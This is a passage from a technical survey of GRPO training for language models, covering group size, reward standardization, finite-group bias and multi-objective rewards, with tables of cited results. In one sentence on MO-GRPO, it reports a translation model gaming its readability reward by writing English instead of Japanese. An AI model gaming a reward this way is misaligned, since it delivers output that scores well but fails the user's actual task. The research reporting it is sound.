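In all 12 runs with an exact formula, the predicted and trained probabilities differed by at most 0.018, summed over the four options. A run in groups of four with three times the bonus ended at 53.8%, as the multiplier above implies. Standardized GRPO has no such formula, but numerical calculation puts the best option at 100% in groups of three, 69% in groups of four, 81% in groups of six and 71% in groups of eight. In groups of four, the division happens to bring the result closer to the intended policy than mean-centring does, but a designer could not rely on this.

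### Matching survey answers

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. Gao and colleagues asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. They trained it on 32,372 question-country pairs, then tested it on 510 new questions.

Let $t(y)$ be the share of a country's respondents who chose answer $y$. The reward for $y$ was $2t(y)$ minus the share of other answers in the group that were also $y$. The average reward is then

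$$\sum_y t(y)^2 - \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - t(y)\big)^2$$

which is highest when the model's distribution $\pi$ matches the country's. In groups of two, however, two matching answers lose the same amount and the subtraction cancels it. Only $2t(y)$ is left, and the best policy for that reward always gives the most popular answer.

The next table shows the predicted policies for a question on which opinion splits 45/30/15/10. At every group size, the predicted policy leaves out at least one minority view.

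| Training method | Predicted distribution | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred, $G=2$ | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.425 |
| Mean-centred, $G=4$ | 72.5 / 27.5 / 0 / 0 | 0.109 |
| Mean-centred, $G=8$ | 67.5 / 32.5 / 0 / 0 | 0.084 |
| Mean-centred, very large $G$ | 63.3 / 33.3 / 3.3 / 0 | 0.058 |
| Team-GRPO, any $G$ | 45 / 30 / 15 / 10 | 0 |

After 200 steps of real training, the average squared errors on the new questions were as follows. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

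| Training method | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Standardized GRPO | 0.508 | 0.207 | not run |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | same average update | same average update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. The trained model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test items, up from 17% of items before training. Gao and colleagues predicted this collapse before running the experiment.

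The row without a group baseline allows GRPO's excess error to be split into finite-group bias and large-group distortion. At group size two, mean-centred GRPO's error exceeds Team-GRPO's by 0.41, of which about 0.36 is finite-group bias and 0.05 is large-group distortion. At size four the two parts are about equal, at 0.05 and 0.06. Gao and colleagues write that larger groups "do not rescue" GRPO, which is true in that it never reaches the target, but going from two answers to four removed most of the excess error. The theory also predicts a smaller improvement from four to eight, which the final figures do not show. However, the error at size eight was 0.153 fifty steps earlier, and runs with different random seeds differed by up to 0.042, so the experiment is too noisy to determine whether that improvement occurs.

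Standardization added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the error, so subtracting the mean caused most of the harm here. This is the clearest evidence that a small group can change a model's learned preferences, but it applies to rewards that compare answers. The reward also contained each country's true distribution, so the experiment tested whether training reaches a stated target rather than whether a model can learn a population's views from individual ratings.

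### Variety in open-ended answers

NoveltyBench tests whether a model gives varied answers to open-ended requests. Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 user prompts, rewarding each answer with its quality $q$ multiplied by $1 + \lambda d$, where $d$ is the answer's average distance from the others and $\lambda = 2$. They drew ten answers to each of 400 test prompts. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of each answer that differs from the earlier ones, with later answers counting less.

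| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| Mean-centred GRPO, $G=2$ | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Mean-centred GRPO, $G=8$ | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=2$ | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When prompted for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two produced 23 in seven of ten attempts. The Team-GRPO model produced six different primes.

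In groups of two, GRPO's advantage for the first answer is $\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$. The distance $d$ only magnifies the difference in quality, and magnifies it most for the pairs that differ most. A stronger diversity bonus should therefore speed up the loss of variety, and raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 did cut the number of distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65.

In exact calculations for a similar reward, GRPO ends at 83%, 90% and 96% of the achievable objective with groups of two, four and eight, and at 98% without a group baseline. Most of the loss is therefore finite-group bias. In the experiment, Team-GRPO's lead in utility was half as large with groups of eight, which is consistent with this. The lead persisted when an independent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged a sample of the answers, and when Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the starting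 point. But both judges scored GRPO's first answer higher, so a developer whose users see one answer might prefer the GRPO model.

### Users with different tastes

A developer may want to give each user what that user prefers instead of matching a population. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) at Apple argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that GRPO works against this because group normalization "systematically biases learning toward dominant preferences while suppressing minority signals". Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each cluster's rewards. It standardizes each new reward with its cluster's figures instead of the group's.

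In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to pick which of four films a user watched next. The data came from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and users were grouped into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. The model was right 65.77% of the time when trained with P-GRPO and 63.79% with GRPO.

The proposed explanation does not fit this setup. Each prompt describes one user, and the algorithm samples all the answers in a group from the same prompt, so the rewards of majority users never enter a minority user's group mean or standard deviation, whatever the group size. Rewards from different users would mix only if different people scored answers to a prompt that did not identify them, and then the model could not tailor its answers to each person.

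Normalization can still change how much each user's prompts count. Wang and colleagues give an example of three clusters with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%, where GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. They conclude that GRPO suppresses the first two clusters and that P-GRPO corrects this. However, each cluster's historical mean and standard deviation in this example equal those of a very large group, so P-GRPO's advantages have the same average sizes as GRPO's.

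The size of the advantages is also a poor guide to a cluster's weight. By the earlier formula for standardized rewards, GRPO with groups of eight weights the gradient of the 10% cluster's pass rate 1.25 times as heavily as the 50% cluster's. With P-GRPO, the ratio is 1.67. P-GRPO removes the finite-group bias in this example, but doing so moves the weights further from those of expected reward. Neither method compensates for the small number of prompts that a small minority contributes.

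Control experiments help identify where the gain comes from. Both methods scored higher in these runs than in the main test, although the model and dataset were the same.

| Source of the mean and standard deviation | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The group itself (GRPO) | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| All past rewards, no clusters | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Past rewards, random clusters | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
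| Past rewards, ten real clusters (P-GRPO) | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Most of the 3.8-point gain seems to depend on the real clusters, so the result does not isolate small-sample bias. The variants in the second and third rows also replace the group's figures with estimates from many rewards, so they should show most of the gain if noisy estimates from small groups were the main problem. They gain only 1.1 and 0.1 points. These two variants should behave almost identically, since random clusters all have nearly the same average reward, so the difference between them suggests that chance alone can shift accuracy by about a point.

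It is unclear why the clusters help. If their accuracies range from 66% to 78%, for example, the standard deviations at those extremes are 0.47 and 0.41, so P-GRPO's weights differ by only about 14%. P-GRPO also learns from unanimous groups, which GRPO does not, and gives easy and hard prompts within a cluster the same weight, but the versions without real clusters do both too. Wang and colleagues found the advantage over GRPO statistically significant across test questions, but this does not rule out variation between training runs as the cause.

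The evidence that P-GRPO protects minorities is weaker still. The gap between the best and worst clusters narrowed by just over a point, and the version without clusters had a smaller gap. In a second task, writing book reviews, the "preference groups" were the star ratings stated in the prompt, so they did not represent users. Two judge models preferred P-GRPO's book reviews 67% to 75% of the time, but in a music task the figure was only 50% to 56%.

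### Adding rewards before or after standardizing

Developers often reward several things at once, such as correct answers, the right format and brevity. They can add the rewards and standardize the total, as GRPO does by default, or standardize each reward separately and then add them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the second approach and then rescaling all the advantages in the batch.

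Liu and colleagues start with an example of two answers, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer receives neither reward, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the other receives one or both, because the standardized scores of two unequal totals are always the same. Standardizing each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when the other answer receives both. Mean-centring without standardization does the same. Liu and colleagues object that mean-centring produces far fewer distinct advantage values in larger groups, but a method can produce many distinct values and still weight the goals wrongly.

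The relative weights of the goals depend on whether their rewards are summed before or after standardization. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that standardizing the total divides every reward in a group by the same number, so the relative weights within that group stay as the developer set them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that standardizing each reward separately divides each goal's weight on a prompt by that reward's spread. This gives more relative weight to goals on which the answers differ less.

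In small groups, however, the roles can reverse. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and a pass rate of 10%, format has a weight of 0.3 and a pass rate of 50%, and the two are independent. The table gives format's effective weight relative to correctness in the average update.

| Method | $G=2$ | Very large $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then mean-centre | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Add, then standardize | 0.82 | 0.30 |
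| Standardize separately, then add | 0.30 | 0.18 |

At a 10% pass rate, both answers in a pair are usually wrong, and then only format distinguishes them. Standardizing the total reward gives the better-formatted answer in such a pair a full-sized advantage, whether format's weight is 0.3 or 0.01. This finite-group bias disappears as groups grow and nearly all of them contain both right and wrong answers. Standardizing each reward separately has the opposite effect. It follows the gradient of each 0/1 reward exactly in groups of two and distorts it only as groups grow. Olaleye and colleagues likewise note that in groups of four, a 0/1 reward has nearly the same standard deviation whenever it varies, so the reweighting matters mainly for graded rewards.

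In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of graded rewards with different spreads. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. With GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing simple English instead of Japanese. They also tested different group sizes with Sarashina, a Japanese model that scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.70 for readability before training.

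| Group size | Accuracy, total standardized | Readability, total standardized | Accuracy, separate | Readability, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The readability reward dominated more as groups grew, so finite-group bias cannot be the main cause. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not reliably help. In translation into Chinese, Llama wrote in another language 69% of the time with GRPO, 71% with mean-centring and 6% when each reward was standardized separately. Ichihara and colleagues also prevented readability from dominating by rescaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation measured in advance. The rewards therefore needed comparable scales, but the statistics used to rescale them did not have to come from small groups. A penalty for writing in the wrong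 language reduced wrong-language output to about 1% with every method.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, using groups of four. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, so standardizing them separately gave format more relative weight. Over five runs, separate standardization improved average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. With mean-centring, accuracy was 29.3% and formatting was never correct. This may be because, when responses in a group differ only in format, mean-centring gives them small advantages, while either kind of standardization gives them full-sized ones.

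Other comparisons found less difference. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Accuracy was 39.0% when they standardized the total reward and 38.8% when they standardized each reward separately, and about 96% of answers met the limit in both cases. Accuracy fell to 13.4% when they added GDPO's rescaling across the batch. The advantages in each group already average zero, so this step multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number and cannot change the balance between goals. Larger updates may have caused the drop. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training occasionally failed without this step. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests with seven rewards, the average scores of GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points for three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest.

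Weights also have less influence than developers might expect when one goal is much easier than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. With either order of standardization, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

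## Group sizes in published training runs, and tests that vary them

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question in 2024, but many later experiments used 16 or fewer. The table lists some published runs, most of which appeared in earlier sections.

| Training run | What earns reward | Group size | Divides by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Solving mathematics problems | 64 | Yes |
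| Wu and colleagues' baseline | Right answers in mathematics | 16 | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues' forecaster | Accurate forecasts | 16 | With and without |
| Mantic's forecaster | Accurate forecasts | 8 | No |
| GDPO's tool-calling test | Correct calls in the right format | 4 | With and without |
| Gao and colleagues' opinion test | Matching survey answers | 2, 4 and 8 | With and without |

These are mostly research runs, so they don't show which group sizes developers use for leading commercial models. Only the last row involves human opinions, and its reward came from survey totals rather than from people judging individual answers. Gong and colleagues write that developers still choose group size largely by "trial and error".

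Developers also have to decide what to do with unanimous groups. DAPO replaces them, but this does not always help. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and got the best results from DAPO with the replacement step turned off.

### Two answers against sixteen

Wu and colleagues tested whether groups of two are enough. They trained three models for ten passes through 7,500 mathematics problems. On each pass, the model answered each problem either twice or 16 times. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

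| Model and training problems | Before training | $G=2$ | $G=16$ | Hours, $G=2$ | Hours, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO problems | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO problems | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

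Groups of two reportedly achieved 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the answers and about a fifth of the training time. That percentage compares final scores, which include what the models could already do before training. Training improved scores by an average of 15.9 points with groups of two and 17.0 with groups of 16, so the smaller groups kept about 94% of the gain. The share of problems that models solved at least once in 32 attempts was almost the same, at 57.7% and 57.8%.

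Both versions made the same number of passes over the same problems and used 512 answers per update. The version with pairs spread those answers over 256 problems instead of 32, so it made an eighth as many updates. Wu and colleagues set its learning rate eight times higher to compensate.

The two versions also had different objectives, because standardized groups of 16 give the hardest prompts more weight than standardized pairs do. The experiment shows that pairs can work well, but the small gap in accuracy could therefore come from fewer answers, noisier updates or different weighting of prompts.

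Small groups are most likely to hurt training on very hard problems. Wu and colleagues argue that, for a fixed total number of answers, many small groups are at least as likely as a few large ones to contain a right answer, provided the model doesn't get worse during training. But their main experiment did not fix that total, because over ten passes each problem got 20 answers with groups of two and 160 with groups of 16. If the pass rate stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one right answer would be 18% with 20 answers and 80% with 160.

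A longer run that combined pairs with resampling of unanimous groups did better than ordinary groups of 16 and took less time. However, resampling changes the objective if the trainer retries the same problem, so group size may again not be the only difference.

They also compared groups of two, four and eight answers without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the relative weights of the prompts the same. All three followed similar paths during training. Reward on the training problems tended to rise with the total number of answers, but groups of four and eight had a slightly larger gap between training and test performance than groups of two.

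### Sharing a fixed budget between prompts and answers

If a trainer can afford 512 answers per update, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Statistical theory gives the best split for the leave-one-out method, whose update is an average over all pairs of answers in a group. Each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(r_i - r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. Sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 pairs in a single group, but only eight if they are split into groups of two. Larger groups therefore give more comparisons per answer, although many of those comparisons share an answer.

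With $B$ prompts and $G$ answers to each, Gong and colleagues give the mean squared error of the update as

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

refining a result by Zhou and colleagues. The first term comes from sampling only some of the prompts, and $c_1$ measures how much the prompts' true gradients differ. The second is the noise from sampling answers that would remain even if the trainer knew each prompt's expected reward. The third is mostly the extra noise from estimating that expected reward with the other answers in the group.

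Let $N = BG$ be the total number of answers per update. Substituting $B = N/G$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right)$$

Larger groups increase the first term, leave the second unchanged and reduce the third. The total is lowest when $c_1 = c_3/(G-1)^2$, so the best group size is

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

For example, if $c_3$ is 225 times $c_1$, the best group size is 16, and a budget of 512 answers should cover 32 prompts. Making groups too large adds less error than making them too small by the same amount. Here, groups of eight raise the error above its minimum by more than three times as much as groups of 24 do.

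Gong and colleagues estimated these variances on several tasks after 150 training steps. The next table shows how much larger the squared error is at each group size than at the best one, based on their estimates. Base conversion is a synthetic task in which the model rewrites numbers in another base, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best size | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ |
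|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 19% | 0% | 19% | 73% | 187% | 418% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 73% | 19% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| DAPO problems | 507 | 24 | 78% | 21% | 6% | 1% | 0% | 4% |

On the two mathematics datasets, any group size from eight to 64 is within 10% of the best. Pairs are clearly noisier. The last row comes from the same seven-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on DAPO problems. By these estimates, an update from pairs would have about 1.8 times the squared error of a leave-one-out update from groups of 16, yet the accuracies of Wu and colleagues' trained models differed by only 1.2 points. The estimates are approximate because Gong and colleagues calculated them from the last four of the model's 28 layers.

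According to Zhou and colleagues, the best group size depends only on the training data and the model's architecture, not on the budget or the number of training steps. Gong and colleagues found that it also changes during training. The best size at the start was often too large for later steps, so their method re-estimates it after 25 steps, after 50, and every 50 steps after that.

The formula describes only noise because the leave-one-out update is unbiased. When rewards of 0 and 1 are standardized, larger groups distort the prompts' relative weights more, so choosing a group size only to reduce noise could increase the bias.

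### Sweeps over several group sizes

Gong and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on DAPO problems with several fixed group sizes. Their method uses leave-one-out baselines and keeps the number of answers per update constant, so the average update should be the same at every group size, and only the noise should differ.

| Group size | Average accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks |
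|---|---|
| 4 | 40.8% |
| 8 | 43.7% |
| 16 | 44.2% |
| 32 | 41.4% |
| 64 | 44.5% |
| Adjusted during training | 45.1% |

The low score at a group size of four fits the error formula, but the drop at 32 does not. In a closely related model, updates with groups of 32 were about as accurate as they could be. The drop is probably due to chance. If so, the score from a single run can be off by two or three points, and many comparisons between group sizes depend on differences no larger than that.

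*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared group sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on seven-billion-parameter models. With the same number of training problems, models trained with groups of 32 made the fewest errors on new problems. With the same amount of computation, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups did better at high budgets.

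Tan and colleagues' result can be reconciled with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the best group size does not depend on the budget, because Zhou and colleagues fix the number of answers per update. Tan and colleagues compare models after the same number of problems, when groups of 32 have used eight times as many answers as groups of four. With the number of prompts per update fixed, every term in the error formula that depends on $G$ shrinks as groups grow. On DAPO problems, going from four answers to 32 would reduce the squared error of each update by a factor of almost ten. The choice is then between a few accurate updates and many noisy ones, which the formula for $G^*$ does not cover. Tan and colleagues also used standardization, so their objective changed with the group size.

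Other sweeps mostly find small gains beyond groups of eight:

| Study | Task | Accuracy by group size |
|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization* | Searching the web | 1: 24.8%, 4: 32.4%, 8: 34.2%, 16: 34.9% |
| *C-GRPO* | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 8: 52.8%, 10: 53.1%, 16: 54.2%, 32: 54.8%, 128: 55.3% |
| *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* | Programming | 8: 15.6%, 12: 15.3%, 16: 15.4% |

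The first row comes from *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026), which tested a relative of GRPO that can also learn from a single answer. The paper kept the number of updates fixed, but its runs with 16 answers per question sampled 16 times as much text as those with one. The differences may therefore come from more data as well as larger groups, although the paper attributes them "solely" to the quality of the training signal.

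In *C-GRPO* (2026), accuracy rises with each increase in group size across five runs. The total rise is only 2.5 points, and the paper treats even gaps of more than four points as comparable to the uncertainty of a single run. Still, if group size had no effect, the runs would have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order. The programming results in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) show no trend, and the middle group size had the highest peak accuracy during training.

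*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) examines how group size affects the gradient. Mishra and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight answers, using three random seeds. Larger groups learned faster, but at every size the answers' contributions to the gradient lay mostly along about two directions. They conclude that additional answers make the estimates of those directions more accurate without adding new directions, which would explain the diminishing returns from larger groups.

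De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Learning Without Critics?*, a study of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole. Smaller groups gave better results, even with the same frequency of updates. These tasks have no prompts, so the groups combined attempts from separate simulations running in parallel. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that larger groups did worse because the attempts being compared were unrelated. A language model's group contains answers to the same prompt, so the result may not carry over to language models.

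### What else changes with the group size

Changing the group size changes the noise and either the number of prompts or the total number of answers. With standardization, it also changes the average update size. Going from groups of 2 to 16 nearly doubles the average update for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and nearly quadruples it for the hardest prompts. Part of that increase acts like a higher learning rate, and the rest changes which prompts influence training most.

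Wu and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. This cancels much of any overall change in gradient scale. Noise raises that typical size, however, so Adam takes smaller average steps when gradients are noisy. Training with two different group sizes can therefore change the model at different speeds even when the average gradient is the same. Gong and colleagues' theory assumes ordinary gradient steps, without Adam, clipping or a drift penalty.

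Measuring accuracy can also miss the effect of a bias. With rewards of 0 and 1, a bias mainly affects how quickly the model learns different problems. A change in preferences between acceptable answers might not affect accuracy at all. In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting simulation, standardization made the model badly overconfident without lowering its accuracy.

### A test that would isolate the bias

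Researchers could separate finite-group bias from these other effects by keeping the group size fixed and changing only where the mean and standard deviation come from. One model would learn from rewards standardized with each group's own mean and standard deviation, as usual. Another would use the true mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt under its current policy. Its average update would equal the large-group limit at every group size, provided training also kept the unanimous groups, which give an update under this method. The difference between the two average updates would then equal the finite-group bias.

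The earlier example in which a different rater scores each answer is a good candidate, because the bias should reverse the learned preference. Answer A wins most pairings there, but answer B has the higher average reward. If the model replies with a single letter, a program can calculate the true mean and standard deviation without sampling. With the same drift penalty of 0.04 and an evenly split starting point, the theory makes these predictions:

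| Source of the mean and standard deviation | Probability of A, $G=2$ | Probability of A, $G=4$ | Probability of A, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group itself | 91% | 94% | 12% |
| The current policy, calculated exactly | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If groups of two ended near 12% in both rows, finite-group bias would not matter in practice, even where it should be large in theory. A third set of models, trained with mean-centring alone, would show the effect of removing the division. The runs should use ordinary gradient steps instead of Adam, so that noise does not change the average step size.

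Noise could still push individual runs toward the wrong answer, so researchers would need many runs at each setting. They could also repeat the experiment with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many updates. The random spread should shrink by a factor of about three, but a shift caused by bias should remain.

Researchers could run the same comparison on longer answers, but it would take more compute because they would have to estimate each prompt's mean and standard deviation from a separate large sample. With 256 extra answers per prompt, a run with groups of two would need 129 times as many answers as usual. Researchers could limit the compute by using a small set of prompts on which people disagree, then compare the trained models' preferences on new prompts of the same kind.

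## Trials of bias corrections

Team-GRPO removed a bias from rewards that compare answers, and the trained models then came close to the intended distributions. Trials of other remedies mostly measure accuracy in mathematics, which shows whether a remedy helps but not necessarily whether it helps by removing a bias. Judging that requires working out how each remedy changes the average update.

### Constant factors and the jackknife

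Hedges's factor, $c_4$ and the $G/(G-1)$ that reverses the shrinkage from mean-centring are all constants when the group size $G$ is fixed. Multiplying every advantage by the same constant is equivalent to changing the learning rate, and with AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, it may have no effect. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying mean-centred rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged if there is no drift penalty. The proof assumes that the small constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible, which may not hold in implementations that raise it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$.

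No published trial appears to have applied the jackknife or a factor like $c_4$ to advantages. The jackknife would scale advantages differently from group to group, because its correction depends on how many answers are right. The standardized update from one group is $s\,(u_+ - u_-)$, where $s$ is the group's standard deviation, so a trainer could apply the jackknife to $s$. In groups of eight, this would give the following multipliers.

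| Right answers out of eight | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual multiplier $s$ | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| After the jackknife | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

With the jackknife correction, a prompt with a 5% pass rate would get 1.73 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% pass rate, up from 1.33. The ratio for very large groups is 2.29, so the correction would remove a good part of the finite-group bias. But the gradient of expected reward weights the two prompts equally, so the correction would be worse for a developer who wants to maximize expected reward. It would also amplify groups with a single right answer the most, and those groups are among the noisiest.

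### Removing the division

Dropping the division by the standard deviation restores the weights of expected reward at any group size. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues tested this by training on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose, but with Dr. GRPO they did not keep growing wildly, so the main reported benefit was lower token use. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length, which directly affects length, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

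Dropping the division also changes the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one answer in a group is right, advantages shrink by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. AdamW cancels the part of this change that all prompts share. In groups of eight, this leaves a modest reweighting, since $1/s$ ranges only from 2.0 to 3.0 across groups with both right and wrong answers.

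Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that this reweighting is useful because of curvature, which is how quickly a prompt's gradient changes as the parameters move. A large step can overshoot where curvature is high. For a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a small neighbourhood of the current parameters. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the steps larger on prompts where larger steps are safe.

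They also prove upper bounds on how slowly training converges with and without the division. The bound with the division is lower by the factor

$$C = \tfrac52 \times \text{the average standard deviation over prompts and steps}$$

whenever $C$ is below 1. This requires an average standard deviation below 0.4, which holds if, for example, every pass rate is below 20% or above 80%. A lower bound on the worst case does not guarantee faster training, however. In their smaller experiment, $C$ was below 1 from the start, yet all methods performed alike for the first 100 steps.

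The proof assumes exact gradients, exactly known standard deviations, one right answer per prompt and prompts whose gradients do not interfere. Without interference, a model can improve on each prompt without getting worse on the others, so changing the prompts' weights affects only the speed of learning. Ge and colleagues measured the angles between prompts' gradients and found them nearly perpendicular at first, but increasingly aligned or opposed later in training.

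The next experiment trained Qwen models with groups of eight and three random seeds per method. Every method subtracted the group mean. The table gives final accuracy.

| Model and problems | Divide by group's standard deviation | Divide by batch's | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, easier school problems | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| 1.5B, harder school problems | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
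| 7B, MATH training problems | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

The batch column serves as a control because a batch-wide divisor does not change the relative weights of prompts within a batch. In the first three rows, batch-wide division accounts for 38% to 48% of the gain from the usual division. Reweighting the prompts could explain the remaining 1.1 to 2.6 points. All the small models used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the choice of learning rate did not favour GRPO.

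In the last row, the three methods are within one standard deviation of each other. The model had already solved 68% of those problems before training. As a result, few prompts produced mixed groups, and those that did had similar pass rates. In another run with the larger model, on harder problems, the usual division scored about 6 points higher than no division, but this was a single run with a small test. An earlier abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* claimed that the division "consistently improves stability and convergence". The 2026 version limits the claim to training in which the active prompts differ in difficulty.

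These results are compatible with the case for Dr. GRPO, which concerns the objective. In groups of eight, the division gives only slightly more weight to hard and easy prompts, and this can speed up learning while still leading to much the same solution. The two arguments would conflict more in large groups, or where improving performance on one prompt worsens it on another.

Ge and colleagues also propose a method that could keep both advantages. It picks prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as usual. In the exact version, the two steps cancel on average, so the update follows the gradient of expected reward. This method reached 87.1% on the MATH training problems, one percentage point higher than training without division, largely because it stopped picking solved prompts.

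With groups of eight, though, the cancellation is imperfect. The method estimates each prompt's standard deviation from its past groups, and these estimates are too low on average, especially for hard prompts. Once the estimates settle, a prompt with a 5% success rate would get only about a third of its intended weight relative to one with a 50% success rate. This finite-group bias works against the stated goal, and larger groups would reduce it.

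### Using the whole batch's standard deviation

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for a batch-wide divisor in *REINFORCE++*. One version of their method subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of all the advantages in the batch, typically 1,024 or more. Another subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean, so it works even with one answer per prompt.

Some proponents of a batch-wide divisor object that in GRPO the numerator and denominator depend on each other, which is true and makes standardized scores too small on average. In a large batch, one answer hardly affects the divisor, so this dependence nearly disappears. A standardized score never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in groups of eight, so advantages cannot "explode" when a group's rewards are almost equal, as these proponents also warn. However, standardization does turn a trivial difference between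 nearly equal rewards into a full-sized advantage, and a batch-wide divisor prevents that.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 competition problems used for training | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| Competition problems from the next year | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics with Python tools | 22.6% | 24.1% |

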